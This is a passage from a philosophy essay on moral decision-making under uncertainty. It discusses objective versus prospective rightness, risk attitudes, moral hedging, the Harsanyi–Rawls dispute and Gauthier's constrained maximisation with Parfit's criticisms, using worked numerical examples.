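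The figures are moral judgements, and rather lax ones. On these values Jill should prefer A to B whenever the chance that A kills John is below one in fifteen, a risk few patients would run to turn a partial cure of a skin complaint into a complete one. If we set John's death at −100,000, the threshold falls to about one in ten thousand. Jill should still prescribe B in the original case, so the argument does not depend on the exact numbers. Philosophers disagree about the sense of "ought" in which she ought to prescribe B.

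### Graham's pragmatic "ought"

Peter Graham is an objectivist, meaning he thinks the wrongness of an act depends on the facts of the agent's situation, not on her beliefs or evidence about them. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, he imagines that Chen can flip a light switch to help someone look for a wallet. All her evidence suggests that this is harmless, but somebody has connected the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. An objectivist would say it is wrong for Chen to flip the switch, though she wouldn't deserve blame for it. Graham adds that she would deserve blame if she didn't flip it, since as far as she knows she would be refusing to help when helping would burden no one.

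Objectivism implies that it is wrong for Jill to prescribe drug B if drug A is in fact the cure. Graham agrees that she still ought to prescribe B, because a conscientious doctor would rather commit a minor wrong for certain than risk the worse wrong of killing her patient. But Smith points out that objectivism provides no guidance about risk, because it evaluates acts by the facts alone. Graham's solution is that the "ought" in "Jill ought to use drug B" is pragmatic, connecting means with ends, and does not express a moral obligation. In the subjective sense of this "ought", a person ought to do whatever the correct decision theory recommends, given her preferences and the probabilities she assigns. Graham remarks that the devil could use the same "ought" in telling himself to cause a plague instead of an earthquake, because a plague will cause more suffering.

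Smith notices that this account brings back a problem Graham wanted to avoid. Graham rejects the idea that there is one moral "ought" that depends on the facts and another that depends on the agent's perspective, because a doctor who hears that she ought to do A in one sense and B in the other still doesn't know what to do. But he distinguishes an objective and a subjective pragmatic "ought", and these can conflict in the same way.

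Her more important objection is that moral requirements do not depend on what the agent wants. Suppose Jill hates John, so that every number in the table has the opposite sign for her. Drug A then has an expected value of 25, drug B has −40, and no treatment has 0. On Graham's definition, Jill ought, pragmatically, to gamble with A or C. But people who say that Jill ought to use drug B would still say so if they learned that she hates her patient.

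Graham later revised his view to deal with this. On the new version, "Jill ought to use drug B" describes what would be rational for her to do if she had the goals we think she ideally ought to have, which are those of a morally conscientious person. That gives the right answer for the hateful doctor. Smith replies that there are many ideals, including those of the perfect athlete, the perfect investor and the perfectly prudent person. If we have the moral ideal in mind when we talk about Jill, our "ought" is a moral one, just as a financial adviser expresses a financial ideal when he says that Jill ought to buy more bonds.

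Smith is probably right about what the sentence means. But Graham can accept that the goals are moral and still hold that the step from those goals to drug B is a matter of rationality. The financial adviser also combines a goal with a general method for handling risk that is not specific to finance.

Graham argues that the method does not belong to morality either. Someone who cares only about her own well-being might become a hedonist, thinking that her life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. Hedonism contains no advice about risk, but she can still apply it by estimating the pleasure in each possible outcome and feeding the estimates into a reasonable decision theory. Nobody thinks hedonism is unfinished because it lacks a decision theory, and Graham sees no reason to treat a conscientious person and her moral theory differently. If someone objects that the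 conscientious person is then using more than her moral theory, he answers that people also need logic to apply a moral theory, and logic is not part of morality.

The comparison with logic helps him less than it seems to. In some uncertain cases a person needs hardly anything besides her moral theory. Graham describes a woman who can press a button that has a 50 percent chance of doing good and a 50 percent chance of doing nothing. If she believes that she ought to do as much good as possible, she should obviously press it. But in Jill's case, the fact that either A or C is best doesn't logically imply anything about drug B. She has to add a premise about how much risk is acceptable for how much gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a moral theory that ranks outcomes does not supply this premise. Even a utilitarian who ranks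 outcomes by total welfare could consistently be cautious and assign less than twice the utility to an outcome with twice the welfare.

Smith argues that the premise must be moral. She thinks an acceptable moral theory has two tiers. The upper tier contains principles of objective rightness, and the lower tier contains a ranked set of decision guides for people who can't tell what those principles require, such as "maximise expected value" and "do what your predecessor did in similar circumstances". A person applies her moral theory indirectly if she follows a guide because she believes it suits the theory, and the guide must give the right kind of recommendation. Smith imagines a painter who wants the most beautiful colour for part of a canvas but is unsure which it is. He follows the rule that it is *financially* best to use the colour with the highest expected beauty. He makes a mistake,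 even though the rule picks out the colour he was looking for. Similarly, "it is morally best to maximise your expected well-being" and "it is prudent to maximise your expected well-being" recommend the same acts, but they are different kinds of recommendation.

Smith therefore shows that Jill needs a moral conclusion, but not that the reasoning behind it is unique to morality. She allows that the guides in different fields may share templates, which one might call principles of rational decision making. Whether the same rule about risk suits every field remains in dispute.

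### Building the probabilities into rightness

Jackson and Zimmerman deny that B is the wrong drug. Jackson thinks that a moral theory has to guide action, and that a fact can guide a person only if it is somehow present to her mind. On his decision-theoretic consequentialism, the right act is the one with the highest expected moral utility. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) explains that this calculation combines the agent's actual beliefs with the desires she ought to have, which supply the values.

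This is almost the same formula as Graham's revised one. Both philosophers combine the preferences of a morally good person with Jill's own view of the probabilities, and arrive at drug B. They disagree about what to call the result. If Jill gambles on A and John recovers completely, Graham holds that she did the right thing recklessly, while Jackson holds that she acted wrongly. Decision theory doesn't settle which description is better.

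Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, objects that a decision can be rational by Jackson's standard and still be blameworthy. In her example, Jill's watch disappears from her office, and she suspects one of six strangers in the room because of crime statistics about his race. The objection does not seem decisive, because Jackson's formula applies to actions, and suspicion is not an action. If Jill accused the man, Jackson could count the insult and the unfairness among the bad results. Mason notes a more general difficulty with using the agent's own beliefs, which is that they may be crazy. By that standard, a doctor convinced for no good reason that a poison was a cure would act rightly in prescribing it.

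Zimmerman relies on evidence instead. In *Living with Uncertainty* he holds that a person ought to choose the "prospectively best" option, a rule he intends to fit any moral theory, including virtue ethics. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this is the option that, from the moral point of view, is most reasonable for the agent to choose. Because this definition refers to both reasonableness and morality, it leaves open which of them the rule about risk comes from.

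Zimmerman assumes that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Jill is conscientious and chooses B, knowing that it isn't objectively best. Zimmerman concludes that B can't be wrong, and so objectivism is false. An objectivist can reply that conscientious people avoid known wrongs only because they can usually find an option that isn't wrong, and that Jill has no safe way of finding one.

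Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, raises another objection to the argument. Suppose Jill's evidence makes it 99.98 percent likely that objectivism is true, and therefore 99.98 percent likely that prescribing B is wrong. She should still prescribe B, and Zimmerman agrees that a conscientious person may do something that is probably wrong. It is hard to see why she may do something that is 99.98 percent likely to be wrong but not something that is certain to be wrong.

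Smith then applies the argument to Zimmerman's own theory. A doctor called Harry has a patient with a tremor, and he can do nothing, prescribe treatment F or prescribe treatment G. Any of these might cure her. If he does nothing, she might lose the use of her right foot. With F she might lose the use of her left hand, and with G her right hand, which would be worse. Harry doesn't know the probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. For example, if the risk to her left hand were one in a hundred and she were almost certain to lose the use of her foot, F would have an expected value of 7 and doing nothing −24. Smith thinks Harry should avoid the risk to the patient's hands and do nothing, although he knows that this isn't prospectively best. By Zimmerman's reasoning, prospectivism must then be false as well. Someone could use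 the same argument against whatever theory replaced it, so Smith concludes that it can't establish any account of obligation.

According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman accepted the verdict about Harry and changed his theory. He now counts only the evidence that a person has actually used in forming justified beliefs. Harry has never worked out the probabilities, so they do not affect what he ought to do. The review describes some odd results. If you borrow a book, promise to return it and then forget about it, you may no longer be obliged to return it, and the owner may have no right to get it back. If you ask a better-informed adviser which of two options you should choose, his answer will be true whichever he names, because hearing it changes your justified beliefs.

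These results suggest that making rightness useful to people with limited information has a drawback. The more closely Zimmerman ties obligation to what the agent has worked out, the more it resembles rationality in Broome's sense, which depends only on the agent's mind. John, who owns the book, would say that Jill still owes him. We can agree with him more easily if, like Smith, we make two moral assessments, one of what Jill in fact owes John and one of how responsibly she chose.

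### Risks that fall on other people

If "maximise expected value" is a neutral rule of rationality, it shouldn't matter whose life is at stake. Suppose Jill learns that A is now 95 percent likely to be the cure. A's expected value is (0.95 × 50) + (0.05 × −100) = 42.5, which is more than 40, so by the values in the table she should switch to A.

Some decision theorists think she could rationally refuse. Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which a person starts from the worst outcome of a gamble and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. Someone who maximises expected value gives a 95 percent chance a weight of 0.95. A more cautious person might give it 0.9, which would make drug A worth −100 + (0.9 × 150) = 35 to that person, and B better. Buchak regards both people as rational. On this view, Jill could rationally take either drug if the skin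 complaint were her own.

But John is the one who will die if the gamble fails, so Jill's attitude to risk seems irrelevant. Buchak has proposed that when we choose for someone else, we should follow their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Johanna Thoma separates three policies: adopting any attitude that rationality permits, adopting one particular attitude, and deferring to the person who bears the risk. Buchak's proposal combines the second and third. Mason suggests that when a risk falls disproportionately on one person or group, it may be more appropriate to guard against the worst outcome than to maximise expected value.

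If any of this is right, two choices with the same probabilities and the same harms can call for different degrees of caution because different people bear the risk. That looks like a moral difference, and it supports Smith's view that moral theories need their own guides. A defender of the neutral rule can redescribe the outcomes, since dying from a gamble that someone else took without asking is arguably worse than dying from one's own. If we set John's death at −200 for that reason, A has an expected value of 47.5 − 10 = 37.5, and the ordinary rule recommends B. But Jill gambles with John's life even if he recovers, so the value of a lucky cure would have to fall too. As with Ann's promise, the rule stays neutral only because we have put the moral judgement into the numbers. A utilitarian who gives everyone's welfare equal weight would reject that judgement and say that it makes no difference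 whose life is at risk.

Caution on behalf of others also has limits. Wedgwood discusses a case of Lazar's in which Alice can survive a lethal attack only by killing Bill, a business rival, and using his body as a shield. She is almost certain that Bill ordered the attack. If he did, he has lost his right not to be killed in her defence, but if he didn't, she will be killing an innocent man. Suppose a conscientious person tries to minimise expected wrongness, an idea that Wedgwood traces to Graham. Alice does no wrong if she lets herself die, but if she kills Bill, there is a small chance that she does something very wrong. She would therefore have to die, however strong her evidence was. Since real evidence is never perfect, it would never be permissible to kill in self-defence.

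So Graham's conscientious person can't care only about avoiding wrongdoing, at least if we are to learn from her choices what other people ought to do. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post replying to Graham, gives another argument for this. Suppose you will soon be able to help someone a lot, help a little or do nothing, and you expect that you will wrongly help only a little. Then you learn that the two helpful options may disappear, which would leave you blamelessly doing nothing. If your goal were to avoid acting wrongly, this would be good news, but a conscientious person would be sorry to hear it, because she cares about how much better one act is than another. This goal gives Alice more latitude, because it can include the value of her own life.

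### Uncertainty about morality itself

In a variant of the case in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jill is unsure about what matters rather than about the facts. Drug B is harmless and will help the patient, while drugs A and C would each cure him completely. But to make A, Jill must kill a dog, and to make C, she must wipe out the last specimens of an unremarkable lichen. A trusted adviser tells her that one of these acts would destroy something of immense importance, but won't say which. It seems a conscientious doctor would again choose B.

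Philosophers who find such cases convincing recommend moral hedging, which means weighing the reasons that each moral theory gives by how likely the theory is to be true. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, offers a moderate defence of it. The best-known version is the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory supports an option. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates it with a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing. She gives a probability of 0.4 to an impartial theory, on which a donation to the charity Malaria Consortium scores 1,000 and a gift to her family scores 10. She gives 0.6 to a theory on which family comes first, and the scores are 40 and 60. Then:

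- Malaria Consortium: (0.4 × 1,000) + (0.6 × 40) = 424
- family: (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 60) = 40

She should give to the charity, although she thinks her family probably has the stronger claim. Defenders of the rule like that it takes the stakes into account. They compare following it to wearing a seat belt, which is sensible even though a crash is unlikely.

The rule has three well-known problems. Some moral codes, such as the Ten Commandments, do not give actions numerical scores. Theories that do may not share a common scale, since only the relative sizes of the gaps within each theory are fixed. We could equally write the second theory's scores as 4,000 and 6,000. The charity would then get 2,800 and the family 3,604, which would reverse the advice. Finally, a theory that the lottery winner thinks almost certainly false can determine her choice if the stakes it assigns are high enough, which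 philosophers call swamping.

Makins argues that all three problems arise because the rule leaves out the agent's own aims. Decision theory normally starts from a person's preferences, but this rule uses the values of the moral theories instead. Its defenders say that it is meant for morally conscientious people, who prefer doing right to doing wrong. Makins objects that it then either requires people to care only about morality, which instrumental rationality does not require, or unrealistically assumes that they already do. He would ask the lottery winner how much she would want each option, all things considered, if a given theory were true. Suppose her answers are 70 for the donation and 40 for the family gift if the impartial theory were true, because she would still love her family, and 20 and 80 if the other theory were true. The donation then has an expected desirability of 0.4 ×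 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40, and the family gift 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 80 = 64.

This proposal avoids the technical problems. All the numbers measure one person's desires, so they share a scale, and she can assign them even to a theory that has none of its own. Swamping occurs only if she would really be moved that much. But if the thief wants the cash equally whether or not stealing is wrong, he maximises expected desirability by keeping it, whatever his moral doubts. Makins accepts this. He regards such a person as open to moral criticism but not as structurally irrational, and he leaves open whether the person is irrational in some broader sense. Makins's rule therefore changes the question, and it cannot tell someone what she ought *morally* to do when she is unsure which moral theory is true.

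Some philosophers think the only advice to give Jill is to do what the true moral theory requires. They can draw support from the case of a Nazi doctor who experiments on prisoners and sincerely believes that their suffering counts for nothing. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that on Zimmerman's revised theory the prisoners' rights would depend on whether the doctor appreciates the value of their lives, which seems plainly false. But the doctor is confident and mistaken, while Jill knows that she doesn't know which choice is right for the dog and the lichen. Even if she picked A or C and happened to be right, she would have gambled with something she had good reason to think was immensely important.

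## Can morality be derived from rational choice?

The thief maximises his expected utility by keeping the wallet. To change his mind without appealing to moral premises, a critic would have to show that rational choice itself leads to moral principles. The economist John Harsanyi thought it does. His *Rational behavior and bargaining equilibrium in games and social situations* (1977) divides the general theory of rational behaviour into three branches. Decision theory covers the rational pursuit of one person's utility, game theory covers several people who each rationally pursue their own interests, and ethics covers the rational pursuit of the common interests of society.

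### Equal chances of being anyone

The utilitarian J.J.C. Smart argued for extending rational choice from one person to many. It is rational to put up with a visit to the dentist to prevent a toothache, and Smart asked why it isn't also rational to make Jones suffer a similar pain if that is the only way to spare Robinson a toothache. Eggleston quotes the philosopher John Rawls's reply that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Unlike the dental patient, Jones doesn't benefit from his own pain.

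Harsanyi's argument fills this gap by having each person imagine that she might turn out to be Jones or Robinson. Suppose that people have to choose a principle for their society without knowing which positions they will occupy in it. Harsanyi claims that a rational person would assume she had an equal chance of occupying each. If there are n positions, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, her expected utility is:

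(1/n × u₁) + (1/n × u₂) + … + (1/n × uₙ) = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

This is the average of everyone's utilities. So if she maximises her own expected utility, she will prefer the principle that produces the highest average, which is a form of utilitarianism. Here are two societies of three people:

| Society | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
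| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Harsanyi's chooser prefers A. Rawls also imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", but he thought they would follow the maximin rule, choosing the option with the best worst outcome. They would therefore prefer B. Rawls admitted that maximin is a poor rule for most choices, but defended it when there is little basis for estimating probabilities, the option it selects is acceptable, and other options might have unacceptable outcomes. According to Eggleston, most moral theorists find the rule implausible even then. It would still select B if the third person in society A had 5.9 instead of 1.

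*The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler 2018) argues that this seemingly technical disagreement about how to choose under uncertainty comes from different moral ideals. Rawls leaves probabilities out to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances represent an ideal of impersonality. The numbers support Moehler's reading. If a chooser thought she had more than a four in nine chance of being the third person, she would maximise expected utility by choosing B. If she knew that she would be the first person, she would choose A without calculation. Decision theory does not require her to pretend not to know who she is, or to treat every position as equally likely. These are ways of making her impartial, and impartiality is a moral requirement. Eggleston makes this point approvingly, saying that Harsanyi does just enough moral reasoning in designing the choice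 for non-moral reasoning to do the rest.

Harsanyi also has to assume that different people's utilities can be compared. *Interpersonal Comparison of Welfare Based on Harsanyi's Equiprobability Model* (Gandjour, 2021) lists this assumption beside the axioms of rationality. Only the relative sizes of the gaps on each person's scale are fixed, so we could multiply all the third person's numbers by ten without misrepresenting her preferences. The average would then be 10 in society A and 24 in society B. Harsanyi's other argument is a theorem that does not use the imagined choice. *Bayesian Rationality, Equiprobability, and Rule Utilitarianism as a Cooperative Game* (Molavi Vasséi) describes it as showing that a rational person ranks societies morally by a weighted average of everyone's utilities. But the theorem does not fix the weights, and making them equal requires the further judgement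 that people count equally.

The thief could accept all of this. He might agree that he would vote for a rule against keeping lost wallets if he didn't know whether he would be a finder or an owner, but then point out that he does know which he is.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the theory of justice a part, "perhaps the most significant part, of the theory of rational choice", but he withdrew this as an error in a footnote to a 1985 article. He had not meant to derive justice from rationality alone, since he had placed his rational choosers under conditions that he considered reasonable for free and equal citizens. *Rawls' Avowed Error in Rational Contractarianism* raises the charge of circularity, since Rawls puts moral assumptions into the original position before anyone there starts to reason. Circularity is a serious fault in a derivation of morality from rationality,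 but not in a theory that only aims to show what our moral convictions commit us to.

### Hobbes's Foole

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier took up the claim that Rawls had abandoned. In *Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation*, he writes that developing moral theory as rational choice theory is a new venture, and that Thomas Hobbes would have undertaken it if he had had the tools. Rawls had asked which principles rational people would choose in special circumstances. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) asks which principles they would use in their ordinary dealings, knowing exactly who they are and what they want.

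Those dealings are harder than a choice behind a veil of ignorance, because other people's choices depend on ours. Gauthier imagines that Jane wants to go to a party, but only if Brian won't be there. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizzas, Jane can treat the probability that he goes as fixed. If Brian wants to go only if Jane does, she has to predict a choice that depends on his prediction of hers. Gauthier calls Jane's choice parametric when her surroundings are fixed and strategic when they respond to her. He thinks that simply maximising one's own utility works for parametric choices but fails for strategic ones.

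Hobbes had described the failure in *Leviathan* (1651), through a character he called the Foole, who "hath sayd in his heart, there is no such thing as Justice". The Foole admits that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them, but he asks whether it might still be reasonable for someone to break one when it is to his advantage. Hobbes answered that a person who breaks his agreements can't count on others to accept him as a partner, and that a powerful sovereign should punish him anyway. According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), Gauthier wanted to replace this second, political answer with a moral one, in which rational people keep their agreements without a sovereign to force them.

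Gauthier's version of the Foole's challenge was the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to betray the other. Two people can each cooperate or defect, and neither one's choice affects the other's. In this table the first number in each cell is your utility, and the second is the other person's:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
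|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| You defect | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If the other person cooperates, you get 1 by defecting and 2/3 by cooperating. If the other person defects, you get 1/3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. You do better by defecting either way, and so does the other person. But if you both defect, you get 1/3 each, when you would have got 2/3 each if you had both cooperated.

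An agreement does not help unless people have a reason to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the problem to Hume, who described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain if they harvested both fields together. But once the first farmer has harvested his corn, he gains nothing by helping his neighbour. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their harvests.

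The farmers need not be selfish. Gauthier uses "egoist" for anyone who maximises whatever she values, as long as her values don't simply depend on other people's. One farmer might want the money for a hospital and the other for a church, and they would still face a prisoner's dilemma. If they cared enough about each other's harvests, the utilities in the table would be different, and they would not face one.

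### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier (1986) sets out his solution in *Morals by Agreement*, where he distinguishes two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever maximises his own utility, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximiser is willing to forgo some utility to carry out her part of a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement, provided she expects the others to do the same. When she expects them to defect, she defects too, so straightforward maximisers cannot exploit her if she recognises them.

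The Foole would say it is better to be a straightforward maximiser. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers, and that a straightforward maximiser benefits from their cooperation without returning it. He expects (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3. A constrained maximiser expects (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/2. Gauthier replies that this assumes people can't tell what others are like. If everyone's character were transparent, constrained maximisers would cooperate only with each other. They would still expect 1/2, but a straightforward maximiser would always get 1/3 because nobody would make agreements with him.

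Real people are not transparent. Gauthier calls them translucent, meaning that others can judge their characters with better than chance accuracy but without certainty. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, reports the calculation for this case, which uses three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
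- *q* is the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward maximiser will fail to recognise him, while he recognises her and exploits her.
- *r* is the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population.

In all other encounters both people defect and get 1/3, so we can start from 1/3 and add the gains and losses. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, and they cooperate with probability p, which gives her 1/3 more than she would otherwise get. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r, and he exploits her with probability q, which costs her 1/3. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever he exploits someone, and the probability of that is rq. So their expected utilities are:

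- constrained maximiser: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
- straightforward maximiser: 1/3 + 2rq/3

If we subtract 1/3 from both and multiply by 3, the constrained maximiser does better when:

rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq

rp > (1 + r)q

p/q > (r + 1)/r

If r is 1/2, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, then p/q is 4 and (r + 1)/r is 3, so the condition holds. The constrained maximiser expects about 0.43 and the straightforward maximiser expects 0.40, so being trustworthy has a small advantage here.

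If only a quarter of the population are constrained maximisers and people are just as good at judging character, the ratio would have to exceed 5 for constrained maximisers to do better. It is still 4, so a constrained maximiser expects 0.35 and a straightforward maximiser about 0.37. If one person in ten were a constrained maximiser, the ratio would have to exceed 11. Even if nearly everyone were, it would have to exceed about 2, because someone who exploits a partner gains twice as much as someone who cooperates with one.

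So Gauthier concludes that it is rational to be trustworthy when enough other people are trustworthy and good enough at recognising each other, but that in a society of Fooles the Foole is right. Gauthier adds that it is irrational to neglect one's ability to judge character, since people who do so can't enjoy the benefits of cooperation. Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier says little about how anyone acquires this ability, although the whole argument depends on it.

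Gauthier also ignores cases in his model in which a constrained maximiser mistakes another for a cheat and takes advantage of her by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds these cases but still finds the argument defective. He argues that it can be read as applying only to one rational person who enters a population of people who simply follow rules. The proportion r is fixed for such a newcomer. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, r depends on what they all choose, and each has to guess what the others will guess. Gauthier set out to solve strategic problems, but his calculation treats the choice of a disposition as parametric.

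Uzan-Milofsky doubts that people can always exclude cheats. She imagines athletes who agree not to take steroids. One of them suspects that a rival will break the agreement. If he takes steroids in response, he also breaks his agreement with the honest runners, because they all run in the same race. The same is true of taxes, and it would be expensive to stop tax evaders from using roads or lighthouses. Gauthier's solution works best for agreements between people who can choose their partners.

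### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Even if being trustworthy serves a person's interests, the farmer whose corn is already in the barn still has to decide whether to help his neighbour, and he would now do better to stay at home. Gauthier holds that it is nevertheless rational for the farmer to help, because it was rational for him to become the kind of person who does. Eggleston notes that this is unorthodox. On the standard view, an act is rational if it best serves the agent's interests, whereas Gauthier counts it as rational if a disposition that best serves those interests requires it. Rule utilitarians make the same change to utilitarianism when they judge an act by whether it follows the best rules.

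Derek Parfit thought that the step fails. His main counterexample, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber sees that threats are useless and prepares to leave. Taking the drug was rational, but while it lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that this behaviour helps to convince the robber. Parfit then changed the example so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts now has no good effects, but Gauthier's view still implies that it is rational, because it results from a useful disposition. Parfit finds this hard to believe.

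In another of Parfit's examples, two people live on a desert island. You keep threatening to blow me up unless I obey you, so I make myself a person who ignores threats. You can see that I am one, which would normally protect me. But in a careless moment you threaten to kill us both unless I give you a coconut. If it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire, I should refuse and die. Gauthier accepted this at first. Later he held that I need not act on a disposition if it has turned out to make my life worse. Parfit answered that even if the disposition had been worthwhile overall, because it had already saved my life once, it would still be absurd to die for a coconut.

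Gauthier could avoid this by holding that it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it is in my interest when I act. But then he could no longer explain why it is rational to keep promises. Trustworthiness benefits the farmer while he is negotiating. Once his corn is in, it commits him to a day's work, and if nobody will find out that he broke his word, he would be better off without it until tomorrow. So the change that makes it rational for me to hand over the coconut also makes it rational for the farmer to break his promise.

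Another of Gauthier's arguments is about theories of rationality instead of acts. He argued that people who accept a theory on which they should keep useful agreements will do better than people who accept one on which they should always maximise, so the standard theory itself implies that they should give it up. Stephen Darwall notes that Gauthier concludes from this that the new theory is correct, not only that it is rational to believe it. Parfit reports an objection by Shelly Kagan. If the standard theory is true, the new one is false, because they conflict. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies. Either way, the argument doesn't show that the new theory is true. When Gauthier later argued for his theory directly, Parfit objected that the benefits of a belief give us a practical reason to make ourselves hold it, but no evidence that it is true. For example,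 people have good reason to be optimistic about an operation if optimism speeds their recovery, but that does not make the operation safer.

In *Two Gauthiers?*, Duncan MacIntosh (1989) considers two things a disposition of this kind could be. It might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes the farmer help regardless of what he wants at the time. In that case he had good reason to acquire the mechanism, but his helping is neither voluntary nor rational. Or it might be a new preference for cooperating with people who have the same preference. He would then help freely and rationally, but nothing would constrain him, because he would be doing what he now most wants to do.

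MacIntosh prefers the second interpretation. Suppose that both farmers come to value cooperating with a like-minded partner at an extra 1/2. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17, more than the 1 that a cheat gets. Each farmer now prefers to cooperate if he expects the other to cooperate, but still prefers to defect if he expects the other to defect. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics think the stag hunt was always the better model of cooperation, because a true prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative solution for rational players. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier also came to think that he should have started from a game of this kind. But this weakens his answer to the Foole. It shows that people who want to cooperate with each other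 can rationally do so, but it gives someone who lacks that preference a reason to acquire it only if he would gain more by acquiring it than by pretending to have it.

Edward McClennen tried to explain how the farmer could act rationally without either a compulsion or a new preference. His *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* connects Gauthier's theory with McClennen's own idea of resolute choice. A resolute person makes a plan and carries it out, even when she would choose something else if she were starting afresh. Suppose farmers who can't do this have to leave a deposit with a lawyer, which they lose if they don't help. Resolute farmers would get the same harvest and save the lawyer's fee, so they do better by their own standards. This is an attractive picture of ordinary reliability, but it leaves open why the farmer should still follow the plan on the second day, when he has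 had all its benefits and only the work is left. McClennen, like Gauthier, answers that an act can be rational because it follows rules that it is rational to have. Someone who accepts the standard theory will say that a rational person might follow such rules and occasionally regret it.

Uzan-Milofsky writes that Gauthier stopped defending the details of *Morals by Agreement* in 1993 and then rebuilt his theory around resoluteness. He no longer described rationality as maximising utility. He still hoped to derive cooperation from rational agency, but most decision theorists do not share his new conception of it. A critic can suspect him of choosing that conception because it yields cooperation.

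### Fair terms

Morality also includes standards of fairness, and an agreement can be unfair to someone who gains by it. Gauthier therefore needs to show that it is rational to insist on fair terms. In his theory, bargainers settle on the terms that make the largest relative concession as small as possible. Suppose a joint project could bring one partner a gain of at most 60 and the other at most 30, and they agree on 40 and 20. Each has conceded a third of her maximum gain. They measure their gains from a starting point that excludes what anyone has acquired by force or fraud. Uzan-Milofsky argues that this brings in morality too early, because bargainers who ignore the advantages they have gained by coercion, and who have equal power in the negotiations, are already impartial. Gauthier can answer that people have no reason to keep an agreement once the threats behind it are gone. That is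 often true, but a strong person who can keep up the threats does not need to exclude coerced gains.

Gauthier thinks that rational people will be narrowly compliant, meaning they will keep only agreements that are nearly fair. If they were broadly compliant, and kept any agreement that was better than none, others would offer them as little as possible. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a flaw in this argument. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, explains that someone who accepts unfair offers has more partners than someone who refuses them, and also benefits from other people's refusals, which discourage unfair offers. In his example, the choice of whether to be just is another prisoner's dilemma. Two people get 2 each if both insist on fairness and 1 each if neither does, but if only one insists, she gets 0 and the other gets 3.

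Koons repairs the argument by making just people stricter. They cooperate only on fair terms, and only with people who have the same disposition, so they also shun anyone who accepts unfair offers. If everyone else has this disposition, it is in each person's interest to have it too. But a population that accepts unfair offers is also stable, and Koons observes that there is a different strict disposition for every conception of fairness. Rational choice may give people a reason to follow whatever standard of fairness others follow, without determining which one they should adopt.

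Another difficulty is that some people have nothing to offer. The general version of Gauthier's formula divides by the gain from cooperation, so as that gain shrinks towards zero, the ratio p/q that would make constraint rational grows without limit. A severely disabled person who can't contribute to a joint project, or someone who will live two centuries from now, offers no gain, so the strong would have no reason to accept constraints on how they treat such people. A defender of Gauthier can say that parents and friends will insist on protection for those they love when they make agreements. This would protect many people, but only those whom someone with bargaining power cares about, and most of us think it would be wrong to torture a child whom nobody loved.

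### Back to the wallet

Gauthier's theory depends on whether people can recognise a dishonest character, not whether they can detect a dishonest act. The thief can therefore be sure that nobody saw him pick up the wallet and still have something to lose, because the people he deals with may sense what he is like. But suppose he is unusually good at hiding it. If r is still 1/2 and p is 0.8, but q is 0.4, a straightforward maximiser expects about 0.47 and a constrained maximiser 0.40. Parfit remarked early on that it is best to seem trustworthy without being so. Gauthier answered that we are too translucent to manage this, which may be right about most people but does not give the exceptions a reason to be honest.

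The thief has not made any agreement with the owner either. Gauthier can say that rational people would have agreed to respect each other's property, but the benefits of being known to keep one's promises don't obviously extend to promises one would have made. Constrained maximisation also doesn't match the ordinary view of lost property. A constrained maximiser restrains herself only with people she expects to do the same. If the card in the wallet showed that the owner was a notorious swindler, she could keep the money, but most people would think he should get it back.

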